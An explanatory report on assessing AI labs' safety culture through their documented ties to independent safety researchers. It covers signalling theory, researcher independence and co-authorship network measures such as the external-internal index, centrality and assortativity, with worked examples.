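# Measuring ties between AI labs and independent safety researchers as a sign of safety culture

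## What a lab's outside ties could reveal about its safety culture

The few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as labs, deal regularly with safety researchers at universities, nonprofits, specialist testing firms and government institutes. Lab staff write papers with these outside researchers, host them on fellowships, give them grants or free use of models, meet them at workshops, and let some of them test models before release. In this report, a tie is any documented link of these kinds.

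Some observers treat a lab's ties to independent safety researchers as evidence about its safety culture. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute has outside experts grade nine AI companies, includes support for external safety research among its indicators. Outsiders cannot watch managers decide whether a worrying test result is worth a month's delay, so they have to rely on public evidence such as author lists, grant announcements and the documents that labs publish with a new model. How much this evidence reveals about such decisions depends on what the lab gives up to maintain the ties and on what else could have produced them.

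### Culture, practice and policy

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in their 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident, and it spread before it had a settled meaning. The same group's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in an organisation and its people, which ensure that safety issues get the attention their significance warrants, as an overriding priority. Other industries have looser definitions. *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body, RSSB, lists several, including "the way we do things around here", and acknowledges that no universal definition exists. For an AI lab, a workable definition is the shared habits and priorities that decide what the organisation does when safety conflicts with speed or profit.

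The emphasis on priorities matters because organisations often know about a danger and carry on. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the study of industrial disasters to AI, and one of its cases is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Some people at NASA and its contractors already knew that cold could make the shuttle's rubber seals fail, but the organisation did not act on that knowledge.

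Because attitudes are hard to see, even from inside an organisation, the IAEA's advisers proposed judging them by their tangible results. They expected every organisation to answer a description of good culture with "But this is what we do already", so they attached several pages of pointed questions. A few concern outsiders: whether a plant has considered asking for an external review, where a design organisation has used outside expertise and how it established that the experts were competent, and whether a research organisation regularly publishes in peer-reviewed journals. The idea of judging culture partly by outside ties is therefore older than any AI lab. But the IAEA meant the questions mainly for self-examination by people who could walk round the plant and talk to the staff, and it warned against using them as a yes/no checklist. Someone assessing an AI lab from public documents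 is doing something close to filling in such a checklist.

Assessors tend to judge a lab's safety culture by its safety practice and published policy, which are easier to observe. Safety practice is what a lab does, including the tests it runs, the releases it delays, the commitments it keeps and the incidents it discloses. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes an example from April 2026, when Anthropic published a 244-page technical account of its model Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from the public because of its hacking abilities. Published policy is what a lab says it will do. The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, whom nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes at length, advised investigators to look for places where conduct differs from professed values, and then to find out what is driving the conduct. In a draft for an IAEA meeting,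 Schein (2014) gave the case of hospital doctors who kept skipping hand-washing through several rounds of rules and persuasion. Reading the hospital's hygiene policy would have revealed neither the skipping nor the reason for it. When someone eventually asked the doctors why, they said that washing was inconvenient and took time, so hospitals put up the dispensers that now hang all over their walls.

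Labs' published policies provide little evidence about their culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* scored the documents in which AI companies set out how they will manage severe risks, and 8 of 12 companies got 10% or less on risk culture. A low score means that the document hardly mentions risk culture, so the company could have a good or bad one. Policies also change under pressure. The Future of Life Institute found that the first version of Google DeepMind's safety framework said the company "would" put development or deployment on hold, the second said its response "may" involve doing so, and later versions had no such commitment.

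*Frontier AI Auditing (2026)*, a proposal for third-party assessment of labs, borrows a scale of safety cultures from safety engineering. The scale runs from "pathological" cultures of blame and denial, through reactive and bureaucratic ones, to "generative" cultures, whose members look for hidden faults before an incident exposes them. A bureaucratic lab and a generative lab could publish equally good policies, but they would probably differ in how they treat people who bring bad news, as outside researchers often do. This is the best reason to think that a lab's ties to outside researchers might reveal something about its culture that its policies don't.

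### What a tie has to cost

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) offers a standard economic account of how visible acts can reveal hidden qualities. In Spence's model, an employer can observe job applicants' education but not their productivity. He argued that education is informative only if it costs less productive people more to acquire. In his example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive worker is worth 2, while *y* units of education cost the less productive worker *y* and the more productive worker *y*/2. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else, education raises pay by 1. The more productive worker will get *y\** units if *y\**/2 is below 1, and the less productive worker won't if *y\** is above 1, so any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the two groups perfectly. If the threshold is below 1, both groups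 get the education and the employer can't use it to tell them apart.

The same arithmetic applies to labs. In this example, whose figures are all invented, a serious lab has found and fixed most of its models' dangerous faults, and an unserious lab has not. A reputation for seriousness is worth $10 million to either lab through easier hiring and friendlier regulators. Each considers two ties with an outside researcher. One is a grant of $1,000 in credits for using its models. The other is a contract that lets the researcher test a model and publish any findings. A damaging finding would cost the lab $20 million, and the chance of one is 10% at the serious lab and 70% at the unserious lab.

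| Tie | Cost to serious lab | Cost to unserious lab | Who offers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 credit grant | $1,000 | $1,000 | Both |
| Right to publish damaging findings | $2 million (10% of $20 million) | $14 million (70% of $20 million) | Serious lab only |

Both labs will hand out credits, so an observer who sees the credits cannot tell one lab from the other. The publication right separates them, because the reputation is worth more than it costs the serious lab and less than it costs the unserious lab:

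cost to the serious lab < value of the reputation < cost to the unserious lab.

A tie distinguishes a serious lab from an unserious one only if it would cost the unserious lab more than the reputation is worth to it, not just more than it costs the serious lab. A small change to the contract can bring the cost below that level. Suppose the lab may review the researcher's draft and delete passages, and this removes three quarters of the expected damage. The unserious lab's cost drops from $14 million to $3.5 million, so it signs, and the tie no longer distinguishes the two. Or suppose the unserious lab faces hostile legislation and would pay $20 million to look responsible. It would then sign even without the right to edit the draft.

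Real credit programmes resemble the top row of the table. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic usually gives an outside safety researcher $1,000 in credits, and OpenAI gives up to $1,000. These credits can help a student with no budget a good deal, but they are very weak evidence of the company's priorities.

Honest signals don't have to be expensive, contrary to a common summary of signalling theory. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, worked through the mathematics for animal communication and found that an honest signal can leave an honest sender no worse off, or even benefit it. The signal stays honest because of the trade-off that a sender would face if it exaggerated. A serious lab may be glad to have outsiders find its faults, since it means to fix them. An assessor therefore needs to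 consider how much the tie would have disadvantaged a lab that was not serious. The amount of money involved is a poor guide to that, and a large donation from a rich company can be less informative than an unpaid agreement with awkward terms.

The timing of the cost also matters. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals in AI into four kinds. A public promise to admit outside testers ties the lab's hands, because breaking it would be embarrassing. Money already spent on a grant fund is a sunk cost. Access that the lab has to renew with every new model is an instalment cost, and an assessor can check whether the lab keeps renewing it. A reducible cost is one that the sender pays up front and can recover later, which describes a fellowship programme fairly well if the lab ends up hiring the fellows.

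The value of outside ties as a signal of safety culture changes over time. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a statement of ethical commitment cannot by itself signal ethical intent, because a signal is informative only while it correlates with the conduct it is supposed to indicate. Once senders know that an audience rewards an act, more of them perform it for the reward, and the correlation weakens. She also warns against treating every misleading signal as a deception. A lab may run a workshop without considering how it looks, and an observer may still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

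### Three explanations for a dense set of ties

A lab may have several times as many ties as its competitors because the people who run it care about safety and believe that outsiders will catch what they miss. If so, the lab would probably work with researchers who are likely to find fault, let them publish freely, and continue the relationship after an embarrassing result. It would probably also keep up some ties that bring it no publicity, and make sacrifices for safety that have nothing to do with ties, such as delaying a release when a test goes badly.

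A lab may instead form these ties for its own benefit, to recruit people, get research done cheaply, or associate its name with a respected university. If so, we would expect the ties to concentrate on young researchers it might hire, topics that improve its products, and partners journalists recognize. We would also expect prompt announcements of new ties, findings that are hard to locate, and rejection of the next application from any researcher who publishes something damaging.

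A subtler version of this is selective support, in which a company backs people whose questions and methods already suit it, so it never has to pressure anyone. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this among 1,210 authors who had published in leading journals. They counted company-years, meaning years in which a given company funded or collaborated with an author. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the total, and one author had 33 company-years, compared with an average of 1.27. Selective support would produce this kind of concentration, but companies that keep returning to a field's most productive people probably would too, so concentration alone does not show which happened.

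A lab may have many outside ties simply because it is large and nearby. A company with thousands of employees, in the same city as two major universities and full of their graduates, will accumulate joint papers without anyone intending to signal anything. Spence reserved the word "signal" for attributes that a sender can change and called the unchangeable ones, such as age, "indices". A lab's founding circle is an index in this sense, and its location nearly is. If size and proximity explain the ties, their number should rise with headcount, and the lab should have just as many links to researchers who make models more capable as to researchers who make them safer. Its lead over other labs should also shrink or vanish once the assessor adjusts for size by dividing each lab's ties by its headcount.

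All three explanations can be true of one lab, and a mercenary motive does not make a tie worthless, since a company that courts safety researchers presumably wants some safety research. A count of ties on a given day fits all three equally well. An assessor learns most from cases where they predict different behavior, most obviously how the lab acted after an outsider published something damaging.

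### How independent is the outsider?

A researcher's ties to a lab are weak evidence that the lab is open to criticism if the researcher has too much to lose by criticising it. The ties may then be better evidence of the lab's influence over the researcher. So the assessor has to examine the researcher as well as the ties. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies to classify their outside testers by financial ties, governance ties and material commercial dependency.

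A financial tie exists when something of monetary value passes between a lab and an outside researcher or group, whether fees, grants, shares or credits. A governance tie gives one party a say in the other's decisions, for instance through a shared director or a right to appoint one. An outsider is commercially dependent on a lab if it could not carry on its work after the lab ended the relationship. These ties don't always occur together. A university group that takes one small consulting fee has a financial tie but little or no dependence. A nonprofit that accepts no money can still depend heavily on a lab, in a way its accounts would not show, if its whole research programme needs that lab's unreleased models.

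In its survey response, OpenAI named the American and British government testing institutes and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, as free of all three kinds of tie. It listed Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio, which also test its models, as free only of governance ties. OpenAI gives all its testers credits as needed and does not regard these as a financial incentive, because the testers use them mainly for the evaluations. That view is defensible, but OpenAI is judging credits that it provides itself. The same index records that in February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund is for independent researchers, so the institute may well count as having no financial tie to OpenAI. An assessor who uses a broader definition of a financial tie would disagree, and has to state that definition before classifying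 any tester.

Labs can pay for outside assessments without making the assessors dependent on them if someone else chooses the assessors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a shared fund, financed by companies and perhaps philanthropists, whose managers would select and pay the assessors. Industry money would still support the work, but no single lab could drop an assessor it disliked.

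### Recording ties and counting them

The basis of an assessment is a record with one entry per tie. Six fields per entry are enough to start with, and two entries from the Future of Life Institute's material serve as examples.

| Field | A donation | A pre-release test |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | OpenAI; the Alignment Project | OpenAI; Apollo Research |
| Direction | Money from the lab to the fund | Model access from the lab to the tester, findings back to the lab |
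| Date | February 2026 | Before the release of GPT-5.5 |
| Size | $7.5 million | Early versions and the final candidates of one model |
| Who controls the output | Unknown until the assessor finds the grant terms | Results from the pre-release period need OpenAI's approval; OpenAI has the final say over its own model documentation |
| Source | Index's grading sheet | OpenAI's survey answer |

The field for who controls the output takes the most work to fill in, and an assessor in a hurry will leave it blank. But this entry shows whether a tie resembles the credit grant or the publication right in the example above. "Unknown" is a valid entry and should stay in the record. Dates matter because ties fade. The journals that Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied require authors to disclose links from the past three, four or five years, depending on the publisher, and an assessor needs a similar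 cut-off.

The source field is included because public records miss many ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compiled ties from a publication database and companies' award announcements. They tested this method on journal editors, whose CVs they could also check. The public data captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor, with a plausible range of 5% to 25%. The sample was small, and disclosure may be better in AI safety than in social media research. Even so, a count from public sources is a minimum, and the share of ties it misses may vary between labs. If one company announces every grant and another announces none, comparing their totals measures how much they disclose rather than how many ties they have.

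Raw counts also mislead because labs publish very different amounts of safety research. The Future of Life Institute's list of technical safety papers from 2023 to May 2026 has 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI and 9 from Meta. If Anthropic and Meta had each written nine of theirs with outside researchers, the counts would be equal, but the share would be about 20% at Anthropic and 100% at Meta. A count therefore needs a denominator, and the choice of denominator determines what the ratio measures. Dividing by safety papers shows how much of a lab's published safety research is written with outsiders. Dividing by safety staff shows how outward-looking the safety team is. Dividing by total headcount tests whether a high count merely reflects the lab's size.

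Headcounts are hard to get. When the institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research, only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", and it was for a team that works on immediate product safety. Ratios can also mislead. A lab that dismisses half its safety team doubles its ties per safety researcher if the number of ties stays the same. A lab that publishes one safety paper, with one outside co-author, has an outside co-authorship rate of 100%, and for the four companies with no papers on the list the rate is undefined. Printing the numerator and denominator next to every ratio is a crude but adequate remedy.

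A well-kept record with sensible ratios only describes a lab's ties. Whether it indicates anything more depends on its predictive validity, which is how well a measure taken now forecasts the later behaviour it is meant to represent. To estimate this, an assessor records the tie measures at one date, then scores each lab's safety practice over the following year or two. The delay is needed because a lab's general reputation can influence both scores if the same person assigns them in the same week. The assessor must also avoid using the same activity in both scores. Pre-release testing by outsiders, for example, is both a tie and a safety practice, so a forecast that counts it as both will look accurate whether or not ties predict safety practice.

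The IAEA could treat unplanned shutdowns, radiation exposure, and the number and severity of significant events as long-run reflections of a nuclear plant's safety culture. AI labs have no agreed equivalent, which makes their culture harder to assess. There are also few labs to compare. In a sample of nine companies, one unusual lab can create or eliminate a correlation.

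## Measuring co-authorship between labs and outside researchers

Joint papers are the easiest ties to record, because author lists are public and dated and name the people on both sides. They are also easy to overrate. In an example worked through below, two of a lab's three papers have an outside author, but only about 13% of the collaboration on them is between the lab and outsiders. Calculating the second figure requires a co-authorship network, a graph in which points represent authors or institutions and links represent joint papers.

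### Choosing the papers

People disagree about what counts as safety research, and their counts differ by a factor of more than a hundred. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, counts about 30,000 safety-related articles from 2017 to 2022, including work on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias. The network study *What holds AI safety together?* uses only 200 papers from 2015 to 2025. Social science PhD students at Columbia University picked the papers by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon, and posted the study online for comment.

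Researchers can also start from a list of organisations. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extended an existing set of safety papers with the output of 35 labs and some individual researchers. It covers groups including METR, Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute, Google Research and Meta. This method can include reports that are never published in a journal. But university researchers who aren't on the list appear in the data only if they co-author with someone who is, so the listed organisations look better connected than they are.

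Searching conference proceedings avoids that bias but misses whatever labs publish elsewhere. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller studied the divide between AI safety researchers, who worry mainly about controlling advanced systems, and AI ethics researchers, who worry mainly about present harms such as bias. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, kept those that matched any of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. They excluded preprints, which are posted online before peer review, partly to avoid counting the same work twice.

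General databases also have gaps. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared the publications of five AI companies and six American universities. They relied mainly on OpenAlex, a large free index of research, but it contained no papers from Anthropic, so they took Anthropic's and OpenAI's papers from the companies' websites. An assessor using only OpenAlex would have found no co-authorship between Anthropic and outside researchers.

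The assessor should choose an inclusion rule before looking at author lists and apply the same rule to every lab. The set of papers should also include safety papers with no lab author, because the comparison with chance depends on them.

### Names and affiliations

An author may sign papers in several ways and may share a name with other authors. In *Who is the best connected scientist?* (2001), Newman built co-authorship networks for physics, biomedicine and computer science. His programs could not distinguish people with identical names, such as two American mathematicians both called Norman Lloyd Johnson, so he built each network twice. Matching authors on surname and first initial merges some people and gives a lower bound on the number of authors, while matching on surname and all initials splits some people and gives an upper bound. For the medical database MEDLINE, the bounds were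 1.09 million and 1.52 million. Merging is the more dangerous error in an assessment of labs, because a lab employee and a professor who share a name would appear as one person connecting the lab to the university.

The next step is to identify each author's employer. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) sorted AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 into academic, industry and mixed by giving a language model the authors' affiliations and, where that failed, their email domains. They chose GPT-4o-mini, which matched a human check on 93% of a 100-paper sample and processed the whole collection for under $20. But 16,462 of the 44,832 papers from 2025 remained unclassified. Of 50 that the researchers checked by hand, 30% were joint academic–industry papers, which a simple count would have missed.

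Their email rules would need to change for safety research. They count addresses ending in .com or .ai as industry and those ending in .gov as academic. This would misclassify the nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, which both use .ai, as industry, and a government testing institute as academic. Assessors of labs need at least five categories: the lab in question, other labs, universities, nonprofits and government bodies. Other labs need a separate category because a paper that OpenAI writes with Anthropic involves two companies but no independent researcher.

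Some people hold posts at a lab and a university at the same time. Strauss and colleagues assigned each author a single institution, giving priority to the eleven they were tracking. That is reasonable for comparing output, but it can hide dual affiliations, which an assessor most needs to know about. A professor on a lab's payroll is not independent of it, even if the paper lists only the university. The safest course is to mark such people separately and compute each measure twice, once counting them as lab staff and once as outside researchers.

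### Building and weighting the graph

The usual method links every pair of authors on a paper. A paper with *n* authors therefore produces *n*(*n*−1)/2 links, or 6 links for 4 authors and 780 for 40. Without some correction, one paper with very many authors can outweigh dozens with few.

Newman's correction gives each pair on a paper with *n* authors a weight of 1/(*n*−1), assuming that each author divides their time equally among the other *n*−1. The strength of a pair's link is the sum of these weights over the papers they wrote together. Two people who wrote three papers together, with four, two and three authors, have a link of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2, or 11/6. The weights of all an author's links add up to the number of papers that author has written with others.

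Suppose a lab has published three safety papers, and no author appears on more than one. Paper A is a small joint project, Paper B is in-house, and Paper C is a large lab report with two outside contributors.

| Paper | Lab authors | Outside authors | Pairs | Lab–outside pairs | Weight per pair | Total weight | Lab–outside weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1/3 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
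| B | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| C | 38 | 2 | 780 | 76 | 1/39 | 20.0 | 1.95 |
| All | 45 | 4 | 796 | 80 | | 24.5 | 3.28 |

Two of the three papers (67%) have an outside author, but links between lab and outside authors make up only about 13% of the total co-authorship weight (3.28 of 24.5).

The Columbia students used the weight 1/√(*n*−1) and called it Newman's, but Newman's paper uses 1/(*n*−1), without the square root. In the three-paper example, the students' version lowers the crossing share to about 11% because it gives papers with many authors more influence. Under 1/(*n*−1), a paper's total weight is *n*/2, so Paper C counts ten times as much as Paper A. Under 1/√(*n*−1), the total is *n*√(*n*−1)/2, and Paper C counts 36 times as much. With the square root, an author's total weight also no longer corresponds to their number of papers, since Paper C alone gives each of its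 authors about 6.2 instead of 1.

| Method | Share that crosses the boundary | Paper C's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with any outside author | 67% | 33% |
| Every paper has equal total weight | 25% | 33% |
| Weight 1/(*n*−1) | 13% | 82% |
| Weight 1/√(*n*−1) | 11% | 94% |
| No weighting | 10% | 98% |

All of these figures are correct. The 67% measures how often the lab's papers include an outside author, and the 13% is closer to the share of its staff's collaboration that is with outsiders. But even with Newman's weighting, Paper C accounts for four fifths of the total. Since labs often publish reports with very long author lists, an assessor should also compute the equal-weight version, or exclude papers with more than a set number of authors and report the exclusion.

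Leaving weaker links out of a graph to keep it readable can also mislead. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) linked a company and a university only if they had more than five joint papers, so Google and Meta did not appear, although both had published many papers with academics. Such a threshold hides any lab that works with many partners a few times each, even though that pattern may indicate more openness than a long relationship with one department.

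### From a share to an index of insularity

Insularity is the tendency of a group's members to publish mainly with one another. A common measure of it is the external–internal index, which Hanneman and Riddle, in *Introduction to social network methods*, credit to work by Krackhardt and Stern in 1988. If *E* is the total weight of links between a group and outsiders, and *I* is the total weight of links within it, the index is

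(*E* − *I*) / (*E* + *I*).

The index runs from −1, when every link is internal, to +1, when every link is external. In the example, *E* is 3.28 and the remaining weight is 21.22, so the index is about −0.73. With the square-root weight, it is about −0.78.

The 21.22 includes a little weight from pairs of outsiders on the same paper. Counting only the lab's own links still gives −0.73. The difference can be considerable in a larger network. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of links in their author network joined people from the same community, but the figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the communities counts once in the overall total and once in each community's total. The right denominator for a lab is the lab's own links.

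Before treating an index of −0.73 as a sign of insularity, the assessor has to know how many outsiders there were to write with. R Documentation's *EI {egor}*, a manual page for network software, notes that a big group can have a negative index even if it has every possible link to a smaller one. The example has 45 lab authors and 4 outsiders, which allows 990 pairs inside the lab and 180 across its boundary. If every possible pair had an equal link, the index would still be (180 − 990)/1,170, or −0.69.

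One remedy is to replace the totals with densities, dividing the weight of each kind of link by the number of pairs that could have had one. The lab's external density is 3.28/180 and its internal density is 20.86/990. The same formula then gives an index of −0.07, which means the lab is hardly insular on this measure.

But the only outsiders in the example are those who wrote with the lab, which makes the lab look good. Suppose the assessor adds ten safety papers, each by four new outside authors and none by the lab. The lab's raw index stays at −0.73 because its own links have not changed, but the density version falls from −0.07 to −0.85 because there are now 44 outsiders the lab could have written with. The choice of papers has changed the result far more than the choice of weight did. The set therefore needs to include safety research from outside the labs, and assessors can compare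 two labs only on the same set.

Hanneman and Riddle describe a permutation test for judging whether an index differs from chance. Software keeps the groups and the total number of links fixed, redistributes the links at random several thousand times, and records how often the resulting index is at least as extreme as the real one. Niezink (2025), in *The E-I index uncovered*, argues that researchers often misinterpret these tests and that the choice of reference value matters. An index of zero means only that external and internal links are equal in number, which is not necessarily what would happen by chance. Hanneman and Riddle's example, a network of organisations that exchange information, has 50 external and 14 internal links and an index of +0.56. The organisations fall into three small groups, so most of the possible links are external and even random links would tend to produce a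 positive index.

A paper links all its authors to one another at once, and Paper C creates 780 links this way. A test that shuffles links individually treats these as 780 separate decisions, so it will exaggerate how unlikely the real pattern is. It is better to shuffle authors among papers while keeping the number of authors on each paper the same.

Maganur and Kejriwal's Normalized Collaboration Index does the equivalent calculation with a formula. If a share *a* of all authors are academics and a share *b* work in industry, the chance that a paper with *k* randomly chosen authors includes both is

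1 − (1−*a*)^*k* − (1−*b*)^*k* + (1−*a*−*b*)^*k*.

If nine tenths of authors are academics, one tenth work in industry, and they team up at random, a paper with 4 authors has a 34% chance of being mixed, meaning that it includes both groups, and a paper with 40 authors has a 98% chance. The index divides the observed share of mixed papers by the share expected from random mixing for papers of the same sizes. For AI preprints from 2021 to 2025, it was typically between 0.23 and 0.37, and between 0.33 and 0.47 after the researchers corrected for papers with unknown affiliations. Academics and company researchers therefore typically wrote together less than half as often as they would have at random.

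Random mixing is an unrealistic standard for judging that gap. People tend to write with colleagues who work nearby, and two universities in different countries would probably also score well below 1. The index is more useful for comparing one lab with another, or a lab with its own past. These comparisons should stay within one subject, because industry involvement varies by subject. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that industry took part in 11% of machine learning papers from 2020 to 2024, while in web search and information retrieval the rate has stayed between 40% and 60%.

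### Centrality and assortativity

Insularity describes how a lab divides its links, while centrality describes where a lab or person stands in the network. The two most common versions of centrality measure different things.

Betweenness counts the shortest paths between other people that run through a given person. If two paths tie for shortest, each counts as half. Suppose one outside researcher worked on both Paper A and Paper C. Paper A has three other authors and Paper C has 39. The shortest path between anyone in the first group and anyone in the second goes through this researcher, who has a betweenness of 3 × 39, or 117. Everyone else has zero. If the researcher is actually two people with the same name, the two papers don't share an author, so assessors should check the names at the top of a betweenness ranking by hand.

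Eigenvector centrality depends on the company one keeps. Newman, in *Analysis of weighted networks*, defines a point's score as proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, with each neighbour counting in proportion to the weight of the link:

*x*ᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ,

where *A*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between *i* and *j*, and λ is a constant that software finds along with the scores. A lab can get a high score by writing with many partners or by writing with a few that are themselves central. A lab that works with twenty small nonprofits may score below one that works only with Stanford and MIT, though the first deals with more independent groups. Newman's older study has a striking case of the same effect with a related measure, in which a physicist with three recorded collaborators ranked as the fifth best connected of some eight thousand high-energy theorists, because those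 three were very well connected.

Assortativity is a property of a whole network. It measures how far points of the same type link to each other beyond what chance would give:

*r* = (observed share of links within types − expected share) / (1 − expected share).

The assortativity coefficient *r* equals 1 if every link is within a type and 0 if the types mix at random. In the three-paper example, 86.6% of the weight is within types and the expected share is 85.0%, so *r* is about 0.11. The same lab thus has an external–internal index of −0.73, which suggests a closed group, and an assortativity close to zero, which suggests free mixing. Both values are correct, and they differ because only assortativity adjusts for the fact that lab authors dominate the example. *Convexity in scientific collaboration networks* (2018) discusses a different measure, degree assortativity, which is positive when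 frequent collaborators tend to write with other frequent collaborators, regardless of the type of institution they work for.

### What three studies found

The Columbia students' study comes closest to measuring labs' insularity directly. It covers 200 papers by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced more of the papers than any other single institution, but they ranked far below elite universities in eigenvector centrality, and the students described the labs as "surprisingly insular". Assortativity among institutions was 0.087, and the students interpreted this near-zero value as support for their view that collaboration across institutions holds the field together.

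The mistaken square root does not affect these results, because it applies only to the graph of individual authors. For institutions the students used ln(1 + *ab*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of authors from each institution. This formula can give more weight to a paper written mostly by one side than to an evenly shared one. If the two outsiders on Paper C came from one university, the paper would give the lab a link to that university of ln 77, or 4.3, while the evenly shared Paper A would give only ln 5, or 1.6.

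A more serious problem is that an in-house paper creates no link between institutions. A lab with ten joint papers and thirty in-house papers has the same links as a lab with only ten joint papers, so neither its centrality nor the network's assortativity reflects how much it publishes alone. The students' case for insularity therefore depends on the labs having many papers but low centrality. That pattern suggests insularity, but it could also arise because the labs' partners are less central than the universities' partners. An external–internal index for each lab would measure insularity more directly, and the students have the data to compute it.

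They also found that a small group of people connects the field. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of the authors in the top quarter for betweenness. Most had changed jobs in mid-career. Part of this result follows from how betweenness is calculated. An author with only one paper has a betweenness of zero, because all of that person's co-authors are linked to one another, and anyone whose affiliation changes between papers has at least two. A fairer test would compare people who changed employers with people who didn't but wrote the same number of papers.

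Commenters on the post objected mainly to the choice of papers. One noted that MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that adding papers listed by similar organisations would bring the total to 400 or 500. Another recommended using a much larger and less selective set to see whether the results changed. The students agreed that this was an important check and planned to do it eventually. They had avoided selecting papers by keyword because they feared it would distort their picture of a fragmented, interdisciplinary field. A third commenter thought that drawing a canon from a few reading lists and forums shapes the conclusions, and suggested analysing citations as well. The students replied that hand-picking papers always involves opinion, which was why they had asked for comments, and that citations are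 harder to interpret than joint papers.

The fellowship objection matters most for labs. Mentors in programmes such as MATS come from other institutions, and fellows may list their graduate school as their affiliation. A project that a lab researcher supervised over a summer can then count as university work, which makes universities look more central than they are. The students accepted that this could be an artefact and said they would check how common it is. Until someone checks, their ranking of universities above labs is provisional.

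Strauss and colleagues also found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies and the universities, in a much larger sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI, 1,178 of which they classed as safety and reliability research. But they mention this only in a footnote and give no figure. The finding also covers only six universities, all American, so it leaves out joint work with Oxford, nonprofits or government institutes.

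The study's tables suggest that the companies do write with outside researchers. Like many bibliometric studies, it uses fractional counting, which gives each institution a share of a paper equal to its share of the authors. The companies appear on 383 safety papers, but their shares add up to only 255. As much as a third of the authorship on those papers may therefore belong to people elsewhere, some of them at other companies. If the labs have few joint papers with leading American computer science departments, they may have found their partners somewhere else.

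Roytburg and Miller study the gap between safety and ethics research, so their figures don't describe any lab, but their method and a warning about how to read the results also apply here. They labeled each author based on the keywords in that author's papers, dropped authors with only one paper, and built a network of the remaining 4,564. Then they traced the shortest paths between safety researchers and ethics researchers and counted how many went through the best-connected people. Their abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging to 5% of papers, but the matching table covers authors, and the top 5% of them by number of links lie on 88.1% of the paths.

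To test whether that is unusual, they built two null models, which are artificial networks without the pattern under study. One kept the network but shuffled the labels, and the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the paths. The other kept each author's number of links but changed the partners, and the figure was 77.0%. The concentration is statistically distinguishable from chance, but nearly all of it would exist with random labels, and it is largely a feature of co-authorship networks in general. In Newman's physics data, an average of 64% of the shortest paths from other scientists to a given author passed through a single collaborator.

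Even if three professors account for most of a lab's connections to outside researchers, the lab's openness is not necessarily fragile, because the same might be true of any university department. Shuffling the labels in the lab's own network would show how much of the concentration exceeds what chance would produce.

### What joint papers leave out

Much of labs' work with outsiders never becomes a joint paper. A tester may find a fault in an unreleased model and report it privately, or the lab may describe the result in the documentation it publishes with the model. Strauss and colleagues excluded such documentation, which is reasonable for a study of research, so their figures omit any outside work reported only there.

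Other papers are written but never published. According to Strauss and colleagues, academic partnerships with AI companies usually involve tightly restricted access, and the company has to approve publication. An assessor can therefore count only the joint papers the company was willing to release, and can't tell how many it blocked. The count also depends on how much the lab publishes overall. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* report that it may be deliberately publishing less to protect its competitive position. Its joint papers could fall for that reason even if its staff worked with outsiders as much as before. Dividing the number of joint papers by the lab's total number of safety papers corrects for a general slowdown, but not for a policy of holding back the most awkward results.

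An author list also overstates some relationships. Senior people sometimes become authors as a courtesy, for lending their name or arranging access to data, and labs can add authors for show. On very large papers, many co-authors have never met. Newman points out that a physics paper with 1,000 authors implies 499,500 pairs of acquaintances, most of whom don't know each other. His weighting reduces the strength of each of these links, but it can't distinguish an outsider who designed an experiment from one who commented on a draft. If a paper states who did what, the assessor can count only the outside authors who designed, ran or wrote up part of the work. Many-author position papers are a separate kind of tie and belong outside this count.

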